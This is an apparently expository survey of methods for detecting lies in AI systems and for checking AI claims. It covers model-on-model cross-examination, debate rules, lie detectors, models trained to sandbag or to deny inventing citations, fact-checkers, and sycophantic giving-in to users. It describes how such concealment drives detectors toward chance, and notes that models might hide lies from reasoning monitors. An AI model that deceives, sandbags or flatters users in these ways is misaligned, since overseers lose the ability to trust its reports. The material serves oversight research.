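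Interviewers can make it harder for a liar to rely on a prepared story by asking an unexpected question, such as where everyone sat. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (2016) describes a study in which researchers questioned the members of each pair separately. Members of lying pairs agreed with each other less than members of honest pairs did, but only on unexpected questions.

Parkhouse and Ormerod tested whether unexpected questions help interviewers detect lies. Sixty students fetched boxes from another building on their campus, and 60 others pretended they had. Ten trained interviewers were right 54 percent of the time, recognising 70 percent of the truth-tellers but only 38 percent of the liars. When they asked unexpected questions about places and times, they were right 65 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Other people judged transcripts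 of the same interviews, and they did better when the questions were unexpected. Someone questioning an AI system also has a transcript and can take time over it.

### One language model examining another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, automated the questioning. One language model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a claim that the examinee has made. The examiner has no outside source of facts. In one case the claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, and the examination went as follows:

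1. **Opening questions.** The examiner read the claim and asked who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera has any connection with marriage, and whether other gods do. The examinee now answered that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, and that Hera is the goddess of marriage and Zeus's wife.
2. **Follow-up questions.** The examiner read these answers and asked for more about Hymenaeus. It can keep asking until it has no further questions or reaches a limit of five rounds.
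3. **Verdict.** The examiner had to call the claim correct or incorrect. It chose incorrect, because the examinee had named a different god.

Cohen and colleagues tried this on about 1,000 factual questions from each of four collections. GPT-3 and ChatGPT each examined themselves, and ChatGPT also examined LLaMA-7B, a smaller model. When a model examines itself, it plays both roles under different instructions, so the examiner has no additional knowledge.

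They measured precision, the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. The miss rate is therefore 100 percent minus recall. The table shows results for GPT-3 and simpler methods on a collection of trivia questions.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model "Are you sure?" | 80.3% | 19.8% |
| Let the model answer "I don't know" | 47.9% | 45.7% |
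| The same, after showing it examples | 70.6% | 49.7% |
| Reject answers to which the model gave a low probability | 39.6% | 84.4% |
| One cross-examination | 81.6% | 64.6% |
| Majority verdict of three cross-examinations | 83.1% | 72.1% |

GPT-3 confirmed about four in five of its false claims when simply asked if it was sure. Rejecting low-probability answers caught more false claims than cross-examination did, but most of the rejected answers were true.

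Precision depends on how many of the claims were false, so it doesn't directly show how often a check raises false alarms. Because Cohen and colleagues also report how often each model was right, the false alarm rate can be calculated. The table gives this rate for the majority verdicts on GPT-3's claims.

| Questions | Claims that were true | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Chance that an accepted claim is false |
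|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (simple facts) | 80% | 78% | 5% | 6% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 74% | 72% | 5% | 9% |
| Natural Questions (real users' questions) | 50% | 77% | 20% | 22% |
| PopQA (simple facts, often obscure) | 44% | 71% | 20% | 31% |

Cross-examination caught a similar share of false claims on all four collections, but it rejected true claims about four times as often on the two where GPT-3 knew less. This is probably because a model that barely knows an answer will get many of the related questions wrong. The check was therefore least informative on the questions where the overseer most needed it. A rejection multiplied the odds that a claim was false by about 14 on the trivia questions, but by less than 4 on PopQA.

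Most of the improvement in recall that Cohen and colleagues attribute to follow-up questions seems to have come from repeating the examination. They credit the follow-ups with much of the method's success because recall was 6 to 10 points lower without them, but that appears to compare a single examination without follow-ups with the majority verdict of three examinations with them. In a single examination, leaving out the follow-ups lowered GPT-3's precision by 2 to 5 points and hardly changed its average recall.

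In 9 to 15 percent of examinations, depending on the models, the examiner's output never included "correct" or "incorrect". Cohen and colleagues counted these as rejections. In single examinations, averaged over the four collections, GPT-3 rejected about a third of claims and reached no verdict on 9 percent. Roughly a quarter of its rejections therefore came from examinations without a verdict. An overseer may reasonably distrust a claim when questioning gives no clear result, but the lack of a result doesn't show that the model contradicted itself.

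### False answers that support each other

To see why the method fails, Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, half of which had the wrong outcome. When the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one false answer under questioning about 80 percent of the time. When the original claim was true, it did so about 14 percent of the time. They suggest that the examinee may have learned many false facts that agree with each other, so the examiner has no contradiction to find.

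In one examination, the claim was that an octahedron has eight corners. When the examiner asked how many corners it has, the examinee answered eight, with three edges meeting at each. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each. The answer describes a cube, so its two parts are consistent with each other. Asking about faces might have exposed the mix-up, because a cube has six and an octahedron has eight, but only if the examinee had not confused those as well.

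Good questions break a claim into parts or test what follows from it. ChatGPT broke the claim into smaller questions in about 75 percent of its examinations, and GPT-3 did so in about 10 percent. Cohen and colleagues think this may explain why ChatGPT did better. Both models also often just reworded the original question, which doesn't catch an error that the model repeats.

Cohen and colleagues also told the models to write false answers, such as that a place called Fontenay is in Antarctica. GPT-3 rejected between 76 and 99 percent of its own invented answers by majority verdict, depending on the collection, and ChatGPT rejected between 87 and 99 percent. These rates are mostly higher than for honest mistakes, presumably because the models could produce the right answers and did so under questioning. But the method does not tell the examinee to defend its claim, so nothing prompted the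 models to stick to their false answers.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The examinee in Cohen and colleagues' experiment could see its earlier answers, which makes it easier to stay consistent with them. The cross-examination rule that Barnes and Christiano added to debate removes this advantage, because a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent that has not seen any later moves.

They introduced the rule because dishonest debaters kept exploiting ambiguous words. In one of their examples, a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10.

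The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first count, and 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second. Each list sounds reasonable, because "between" can include the end points or leave them out, but 5 appears in both lists. A judge who follows the dispute into only one half of the argument may never notice this, because the debater can choose a meaning after learning which half is disputed.

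Under the cross-examination rule, the opponent first asks a saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which half the opponent will attack, and it has no good answer:

- If it says no, the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left.
- If it says yes, the opponent asks whether "between 0 and 5" also includes 5. If it does, the argument counts 5 twice. If it doesn't, the first count is wrong, because only 2 and 3 are left.
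- If different copies give different answers, the opponent quotes both to the judge.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the answers a debater quotes. This matters when a judge has little time and the ambiguity is harder to explain. In the debates about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air. The dishonest debater used one meaning to defend one step and the other to defend the next.

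In the idealised theory, the rule allows debate to solve any problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for a judge to read. The opponent can ask a copy of the debater about any part of a huge argument, so the debater in effect has to settle every detail at the start. The proof assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows and can therefore predict how the copies will answer.

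Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people. They could not copy the debaters, so they had to rely on good faith. If an answer seemed to have changed to suit the current dispute, the debaters went back to the earlier round, agreed on an answer and replayed the debate from there. The rule seemed to help, but Barnes and Christiano do not report how much it improved judges' accuracy.

A debater could still avoid giving a definite answer, although Barnes and Christiano hope the opponent could then show the judge the evasion. They also worry that the rule may make training unstable, because it rewards a debater for giving answers that agree with those of its own copies but are hard for its opponent to predict. And a debater who settles on a false story at the start and sticks to it will never contradict itself. The opponent must then find the flaw in the story, and the debater can make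 that almost impossible by using an obfuscated argument.

### Unrelated questions

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, found that models instructed to deceive often keep up a lie when asked a follow-up question. They therefore built a lie detector that follows a suspicious statement with 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to it. The detector puts each question to a fresh copy of the conversation, as in Barnes and Christiano's rule, so that one answer cannot affect the next. This method does not look for contradictions, and it does not require knowing whether the statement is true.

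Half of the questions concern lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?" Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 are ambiguous or meaningless, including one in an invented language. The detector counts each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results and a constant to get a score s. The estimated probability that the model has lied is

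1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)).

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the weights using about 1,800 true and false answers from GPT-3.5, which they had told either to be honest or to lie. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly when asked normally. They then tested the detector on other kinds of lies without changing the weights. The table shows the detector's AUROC for distinguishing lies from honest answers, where guessing would score 0.5.

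| Source of the lies | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 told to lie about new topics | above 0.99 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Two other small models told to lie | 0.80 and 0.88 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| Role-plays in which lying would help | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The role-plays come closest to lies that an overseer might worry about, because nobody told the model to lie. In one, the model plays a pet shop salesperson who has to sell dogs of an unhealthy breed, and a customer asks about their health. The factual questions were almost useless here, with an AUROC of 0.53, since lying to sell a dog doesn't require lying about unrelated facts. The detector did better in most tests when it used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of its answer. For lies in which the model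 agreed with a wrong suggestion, this raised the AUROC from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.74.

The detector seems to measure how likely a model is to lie next. Its scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how often the model lied afterwards. It raised false alarms when a model had instructions to lie but had not yet lied, and it missed earlier lies when the model had instructions to tell the truth from then on. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It would therefore not help an overseer find honest mistakes, which cross-examination caught fairly often.

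Pacchiardi and colleagues do not know why meaningless questions reveal lies, so it is hard to predict when such questions will stop working. An overseer also has to choose the score above which to treat a statement as a lie. The best cut-off varied between some of the experiments, and finding it requires examples the overseer already knows are lies.

### A test on newer models

In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published a larger test of lie detectors, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). The researchers first used 31 models, the largest with about a trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions it could answer and gave it either one of 64 instructions to lie or one of 64 instructions to be honest. Half of the instructions to lie also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

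They compared four detectors. The first used the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, following Pacchiardi and colleagues. The second read the model's internal activity while it wrote its answer. The third asked the model if it had lied and read its internal activity as it said yes or no, so it could flag the answer even if the model denied lying. The fourth used another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, to read the reasoning that the model had written before its answer. All four tended to work better on more capable models.

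Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models, based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, to conceal something. Some secretly treated the user as a woman or as a man, and some deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. When asked about AI safety, others invented academic citations, much like the lighthouse book, and denied doing so.

The table shows median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

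| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to conceal something |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Internal activity when asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The exact size of the drop is uncertain. Cooney and colleagues describe the first column as results for the same two Qwen models, but their separate results for those models range from 0.76 to 0.95. At a balanced accuracy of 0.5, an overseer learns nothing from a detector's verdict.

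Part of the problem was that Cooney and colleagues set the cut-off so that each detector would flag 1 percent of ordinary answers, which turned out to work poorly for the trained models. The detector that read internal activity during the answer still had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75 percent of the time. The detector that used unrelated questions had an AUROC of 0.62.

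The kind of lie also mattered. When Cooney and colleagues told models to hide that they knew the user's gender, without training them to, the unrelated questions and the detector that read activity during the answer already performed close to chance, so training can't explain that failure. The detector that used questions about lying still scored 0.85 on these models, so training probably did cause its later drop.

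The model that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but the test favoured it because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning showed what the model believed. They also did not tell any model to hide its lies from someone reading its reasoning, and more capable models may be better at hiding them.

### Whether the test models were lying

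Cooney and colleagues kept only those examples because they doubt that the models in earlier tests were lying. Someone can train a model to say that the sky is green, but the model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce those words without any belief about the sky. A detector that finds no lie would be right in both cases, but the experimenters would record a miss.

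They looked at seven families of trained models from earlier research and found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. In several cases, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One team that trained models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

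Many of these models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which answers questions about itself unreliably. Cooney and colleagues asked the original model about four hidden habits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations. It confessed to them in 18 to 20 percent of its answers, compared with at most 2.5 percent for the original Qwen models. If a model's answers about itself are this unreliable, a false denial is weak evidence that it is lying.

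To test their own models, Cooney and colleagues asked questions that depended on the hidden belief without mentioning it. They gave a model trained to treat the user as a woman the sentence "Yesterday I went to the bakery" to translate into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The model used the feminine form, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Across many such questions, the models based on the older Qwen model acted on the hidden belief 60 percent of the time, and those based on the newer one did so 78 percent of the time. An overseer who compared the translation with the denial could also suspect a lie, but would first have to think of asking about gender.

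This way of building tests leaves out the lies that are hardest to find. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first find another setting in which it reveals what it believes, and doing so is itself a kind of lie detection. If the model never revealed its belief, they could not prove the lie and would have to leave it out of the test.

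## Automated fact-checking against stored and retrieved knowledge

Questioning a model fails when its false answers support one another, because the questioner has nothing else to compare them with. An automated fact-checker tests each claim against a reference work, search results, or what another language model learned in training. Developers use such checkers to score models, and an overseer can use one to screen an answer that would take hours to check by hand.

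### One claim at a time

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, illustrate the usual procedure with a chatbot's answer to the question of what makes beetroot so red. The answer credits "a special helper called betacyanin". It adds that betacyanins are a type of anthocyanin, a group of water-soluble pigments common in fruits and vegetables. The checker then works as follows:

1. **Split.** A language model turns the answer into claims that make sense alone: beetroot gets its red colour from betacyanin, betacyanins are a type of anthocyanin, anthocyanins are water-soluble pigments, and anthocyanins are common in fruits and vegetables. It leaves out the remark that betacyanin is like a superhero's cape, which nobody could verify.
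2. **Search.** The checker enters each claim into Google and keeps the titles and snippets of up to ten results.
3. **Judge.** A language model decides whether the results support the whole claim, contradict any part of it, or leave it open. Here, the claim that betacyanins are anthocyanins is false, because they belong to a different family of pigments, the betalains.
4. **Add up.** If the results support the other three claims, the answer's precision is 3/4, or 75 percent.

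Precision alone would favour a model that stated one safe fact and stopped. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims typical for that kind of question, capped at 1. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. If answers about food typically contained six claims, the beetroot answer would have a recall of 50 percent and a score of 60 percent.

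The method grew out of FEVER, a 2018 collection of single claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. In 2023 FActScore applied the idea to biographies written by language models, splitting each into short facts. SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google in 2024 and had a model write the search queries. VeriScore, from the same year, no longer assumed that every statement can be checked. When human raters compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from the same texts, they preferred VeriScore's 93 percent of the time.

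A claim can be true even if the checker can't support it. Song and colleagues asked people to judge 320 claims from model answers using only the search results, and these judges found support for just 55 percent. Often the results did not mention part of the claim, or the claim was too vague to look up. An overseer who rejected every unsupported claim would probably reject many true ones.

Splitting the text can also change its meaning. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a sentence saying that John Smith supported government regulation in a podcast on electric cars. A checker that extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations" may find that he opposes them in healthcare and reject a true sentence. Their program, Claimify, adds missing context in brackets and sets aside sentences whose meaning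 it cannot determine. In their tests, it set aside at most 5.4 percent of sentences for this reason.

Newer systems search only when the evidence they already have is inconclusive. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod, 2026) describes a checker that starts with a scientific claim and one document, such as the abstract of a paper. It splits the claim into facts of at most 25 words and finds the most relevant passage for each. A small model then estimates the probability that the passage supports the fact. The checker counts 80 percent or more as support and 25 percent or less as refutation. If the probability falls between those thresholds, the checker searches trusted sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization, then estimates again. Another model reads the results and gives a verdict on the whole claim.

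The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50 percent.

| Checker | Biomedical claims | Climate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 62.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini with search | 66.9% | 71.2% |
| Vinod's system | 68.7% | 73.8% |

GPT-5 Mini is a small model from 2025, and larger models released since then may well do better, but the scores are low for a tool meant to determine whether other answers are right. The model that gives the final verdict mattered most. When Vinod replaced it with a majority vote among the facts, a combined measure of precision and recall fell by 14.6 points, compared with 4.7 points for removing the search. The majority vote probably did worse because one false part makes a whole claim false, even if most of its parts are true.

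### Checking from memory and checking with a search engine

A language model can also check claims without looking anything up, by relying on what it learned in training. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) compared the two approaches in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write 47 news reports from prompts that contained errors, such as a wrong date for a tennis final or a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. They split the reports by hand into 697 claims, looked up each one, and found 165 true and 532 false. GPT-4o then judged the claims, first from memory and then with the top five search results for each.

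| Claims | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, checked from memory | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| True, checked with search | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| False, checked from memory | 5% | 39% | 56% |
| False, checked with search | 13% | 72% | 16% |

Searching raised the share of right verdicts from 50 to 71 percent, but it also raised the share of wrong verdicts from 5 to 13 percent, so each verdict became weaker evidence. By Bayes' rule, a rejection from memory multiplied the odds that a claim was false by about 16, while a rejection after a search multiplied them by only about 5.

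An overseer who accepted only the claims that GPT-4o confirmed would have done better without the search. Working from memory alone, GPT-4o confirmed fewer false claims and more true ones, because it failed to reach a verdict five times as often on false claims as on true ones. After a search, it failed to reach a verdict about equally often on both.

The test probably favoured memory, because GPT-4o had written the reports and many of their true details must have come from its training. The search was also basic. Yao and colleagues used each claim as the query and gave the model only short extracts, and they traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant results. In 10 other cases, the search found nothing and the model gave a wrong verdict. They suggest that empty results may have led the model to label claims false.

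Memory was much less useful for obscure subjects. Without searching, GPT-4o gave a wrong verdict, faulty reasoning or no verdict on 39 percent of claims from national and international news, but on 80 percent of claims from local news.

### Events after the training data ends

A model's stored knowledge ends at its knowledge cut-off, the date its training data stops. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o checked claims from before 2024 with 70 percent accuracy and claims from 2025 with 49 percent accuracy. Newer models have later cut-offs but the same problem. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, on facts that had changed after its training. Without search, the model answered 24 of 103 questions correctly, presumably by inferring or guessing what had changed.

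Ignorance of recent events does little harm if the model admits it. A few hours after American forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, acknowledged that its information dated from late 2025 but said that reports of the capture "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

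Both replies treated a missing record as evidence that the event had not happened. That is reasonable only if the event would have left a record had it happened. If a volcano had erupted in Massachusetts in 2015, the training data of a model trained in 2024 would almost certainly mention it. The same data would contain no record of a capture in 2026 whether or not it took place, so the missing record should not have changed the model's confidence. The capture was improbable beforehand, but the user's question was some evidence that it had occurred.

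When researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR therefore blames the cut-off less than the decision not to search. Searching takes time and costs money, so companies use automated rules, which they do not publish, to decide which questions need it. Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to use less computation on the answer. If so, the question's premise went unchecked partly because it seemed implausible, though a check would have confirmed it.

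Providing evidence may not always help either. *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro* (Coleman, 2026), a Microsoft help forum post written four months after the event, describes a user giving the company's chatbot links and screenshots from *The New York Times* and the Department of Defense. According to the post, the chatbot insisted that the sites were not real. If this single user's account is accurate, the chatbot relied on outdated knowledge to reject evidence that could have corrected that knowledge.

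### When the reference contradicts itself

Fact-checkers usually assume that the reference is right, or at least consistent. In 2025, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues tested this assumption in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. Their program, CLAIRE, takes a fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for passages that conflict with it. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed that 23 of those contradicted something else in Wikipedia.

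That is 3.3 percent of the sample, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.0 percent. The true rate is probably higher, because the program can overlook contradictions and nobody checked the facts it passed. The interval corresponds to between 38 and 122 million facts across the whole English Wikipedia.

In one case, a Wikipedia table stated that the French title of Duke of Châtellerault was created in 1492. Other Wikipedia articles say it was created in 1515 and give 1492 as the year the first duke was born. A checker could therefore accept the wrong date if it stops at the first supporting passage, or reject the right date if it finds only the table. More than half of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected were about numbers, and many of these involved numbers that differed by only one, often years.

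Such contradictions also affect the tests researchers use to score fact-checkers. In FEVEROUS, a later collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, 7.3 percent of the claims labelled as supported conflict with another passage. A checker that marks one of these claims as contradicted has real evidence for doing so, but the test counts its answer as an error.

Finding contradictions automatically is still hard. Semnani and colleagues built a test from 478 facts, of which 196 were inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia. The best system, CLAIRE running on GPT-4o, had an AUROC of 75.1 percent, where guessing would give 50. It classified 69 percent of the facts correctly, compared with 59 percent for a program that always answered "consistent". Its false alarms often came from confusing two people with the same name or treating a rounded number as a contradiction.

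The reference may also lack information on a subject. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three model families write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. In a random sample, the sources confirmed 68.4 percent of the claims, refuted about 1 percent, and could not settle 30.5 percent. The unsettled claims could be obscure but true, or plausible inventions, and the evidence could not show which. Ellery's lighthouse book would have fallen into this group if neither Wikipedia nor those websites mentioned it.

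### Models that make the same mistakes

When no reference covers a claim, a developer may ask another model to judge it from memory. This works only if the second model doesn't share the first one's false beliefs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often two models agree than their accuracy would predict. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so their results match on 82 percent. If they match on 91 percent instead, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they give it.

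Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models give many of the same correct answers. But the relationship remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

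For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. It marked only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although Llama scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent. If the smaller Qwen model was also right 41 percent of the time when it wrote its answers out, the judge must have marked at least half of its wrong answers as correct.

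Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more similar errors among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. These results can be consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that a large Llama model repeated only about a tenth of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors, because a tenth is far more than chance when a question has many possible wrong answers.

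Using more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as the number of independent judges that a group is worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They set up ten judges from five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts, and asked them which of two responses was better. The correlation was 0.206, so the ten were worth 10 ÷ 2.85, or about 3.5 independent judges.

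Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On a separate set of safety questions, their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71 percent.

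The judges in this study compared whole responses and did not check facts, so the exact figures may not apply to fact-checking. The formula also measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how often the majority will be right. Combining six strong models with five weaker ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. Yet the mixed group was right 91.5 percent of the time, while the three strong models alone reached 93.3 percent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find which mistakes the judges share before relying on their votes.

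### How a model weighs new evidence

A checker that searches must still decide what to do when a source contradicts what the model learned in training. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models up to GPT-5 in about 670,000 trials. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it that a named news site gave a certain figure and asked for its answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites ranged from reliable to unreliable, and they paired sites with figures at random.

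| First answer | What the model did next | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept it | 28.3% |
| Right | Abandoned it | 8.2% |
| Wrong | Moved towards the truth | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% |
| Wrong | Kept it | 20.1% |

Models that started out wrong moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it. Most of the figures were false by design, and real sources are presumably right more often, so searching should do less harm in practice. But the models barely distinguished good evidence from bad. When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared two claims about the same question, GPT-5 did best, but it changed its answer more for the more helpful claim only 55 percent of the time. Nearly every model changed its answer more for the more reliable of two sources just 51 or 52 percent of the time, where chance would give 50.

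The models' own ratings of the sites correlated at 0.41 with published reliability scores, but the models made little use of this information unless a prompt told them to rate the source first. Newer and larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at weighing sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found a similar weakness. It instructed models to ignore an unreliable source while writing a summary, and none kept the source's content out entirely.

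Models were also more likely to update in the right direction on the sets of questions where their first answers were more accurate, so outside information helped least where they most needed it. This may be because judging whether a new figure is plausible takes some knowledge of the subject, a difficulty human overseers also face.

Users also correct models, and a model has to decide whether the user is right. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pressed for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when it was wrong. The user gave no reasons but sometimes claimed expertise, repeated the demand, or named a textbook that the model could not open.

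Llama 3.3 70B gave in to mistaken users in 96 to 100 percent of conversations, depending on the kind of pressure. It gave in equally often to users who were right, so its agreement was no evidence that a user was right. Two versions of GPT-6 gave in to mistaken users at most 25 percent of the time, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections than the other models.

To separate good judgment from stubbornness, Basta and colleagues used a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). It takes how often a model gives in to users who are right and how often it gives in to users who are wrong, converts both rates into positions on a bell curve, and subtracts the second from the first. A model scores 0 if it gives in equally often to both groups, and about 1.6 if it gives in to 70 percent of users who are right and 15 percent of those who are wrong. The GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2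 and three Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama gave in too often for its score to be meaningful.

Five of the seven models gave in more readily when the user named a textbook than when the user simply disagreed, and four of them became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the titles could have used them to judge better. These four behaved much like a reader who takes any reference as a sign of accuracy.

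Basta and colleagues also told models to change an answer only if the evidence held up when they re-examined it. When users claimed authority, this instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to users who were wrong from 97 to 11 percent, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99 to 38 percent. The instruction made GPT-6 Luna less willing to change its answers but no better at judging when it should. Basta and colleagues conclude that models probably need some way to verify what users tell them, such as looking it up in a source.

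## How well people judge AI answers they cannot verify

The models that Basta and colleagues tested had trouble telling users who were right from users who were wrong. People have similar trouble telling right AI answers from wrong ones. Several experiments have measured this by showing people both kinds of answer and recording which ones they accept. Researchers call it over-reliance when someone accepts a wrong answer from an AI. Most of these experiments also varied what came with the answer, such as an explanation or a list of sources, to find out what helps.

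### Explanations and search results

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of checking a doubtful claim, looking it up and asking a chatbot about it. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims, based on Wikipedia, to be as misleading as possible.

One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program. A third saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had generated from the same paragraphs, including a verdict on whether the claim was true. A fourth saw two GPT-3.5 explanations, one for the claim and one against it. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

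GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly when that verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |

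Overall, people with the explanation were right 74 percent of the time and people with the paragraphs 73 percent. Those with the explanation also took only about one minute per claim, instead of two and a half. But people accepted 65 percent of the wrong explanations, compared with 87 percent of the right ones, so their acceptance was weak evidence that the AI was right. By Bayes' rule, it divided the odds that the AI was wrong by only 1.3. Someone who always copied GPT-3.5's verdict would have been right about 78 percent of the time, slightly more often than the people who read its explanations.

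People who trusted a wrong explanation often wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the subject. When people correctly rejected one, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41 percent of cases). For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave the same places of death and burial.

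Background knowledge was a less reliable guide. When people wrongly rejected a correct explanation, they had most often relied on personal knowledge or a guess. One false claim was that prisoners on Alcatraz could earn time in a music room. A participant who had once toured the prison seemed to remember hearing this and judged the claim true.

When the explanation was wrong, people who also saw the paragraphs judged correctly 43 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people who saw only the paragraphs. The explanation may have drawn their attention away from the paragraphs, although with 16 people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

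### Arguments on both sides

Showing arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance but also made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was right. Compared with a single explanation, it raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on claims the AI got wrong and lowered it by 14 points on the rest. If the AI is wrong a fraction w of the time, the two methods do equally well when

14 × (1 − w) = 21 × w,

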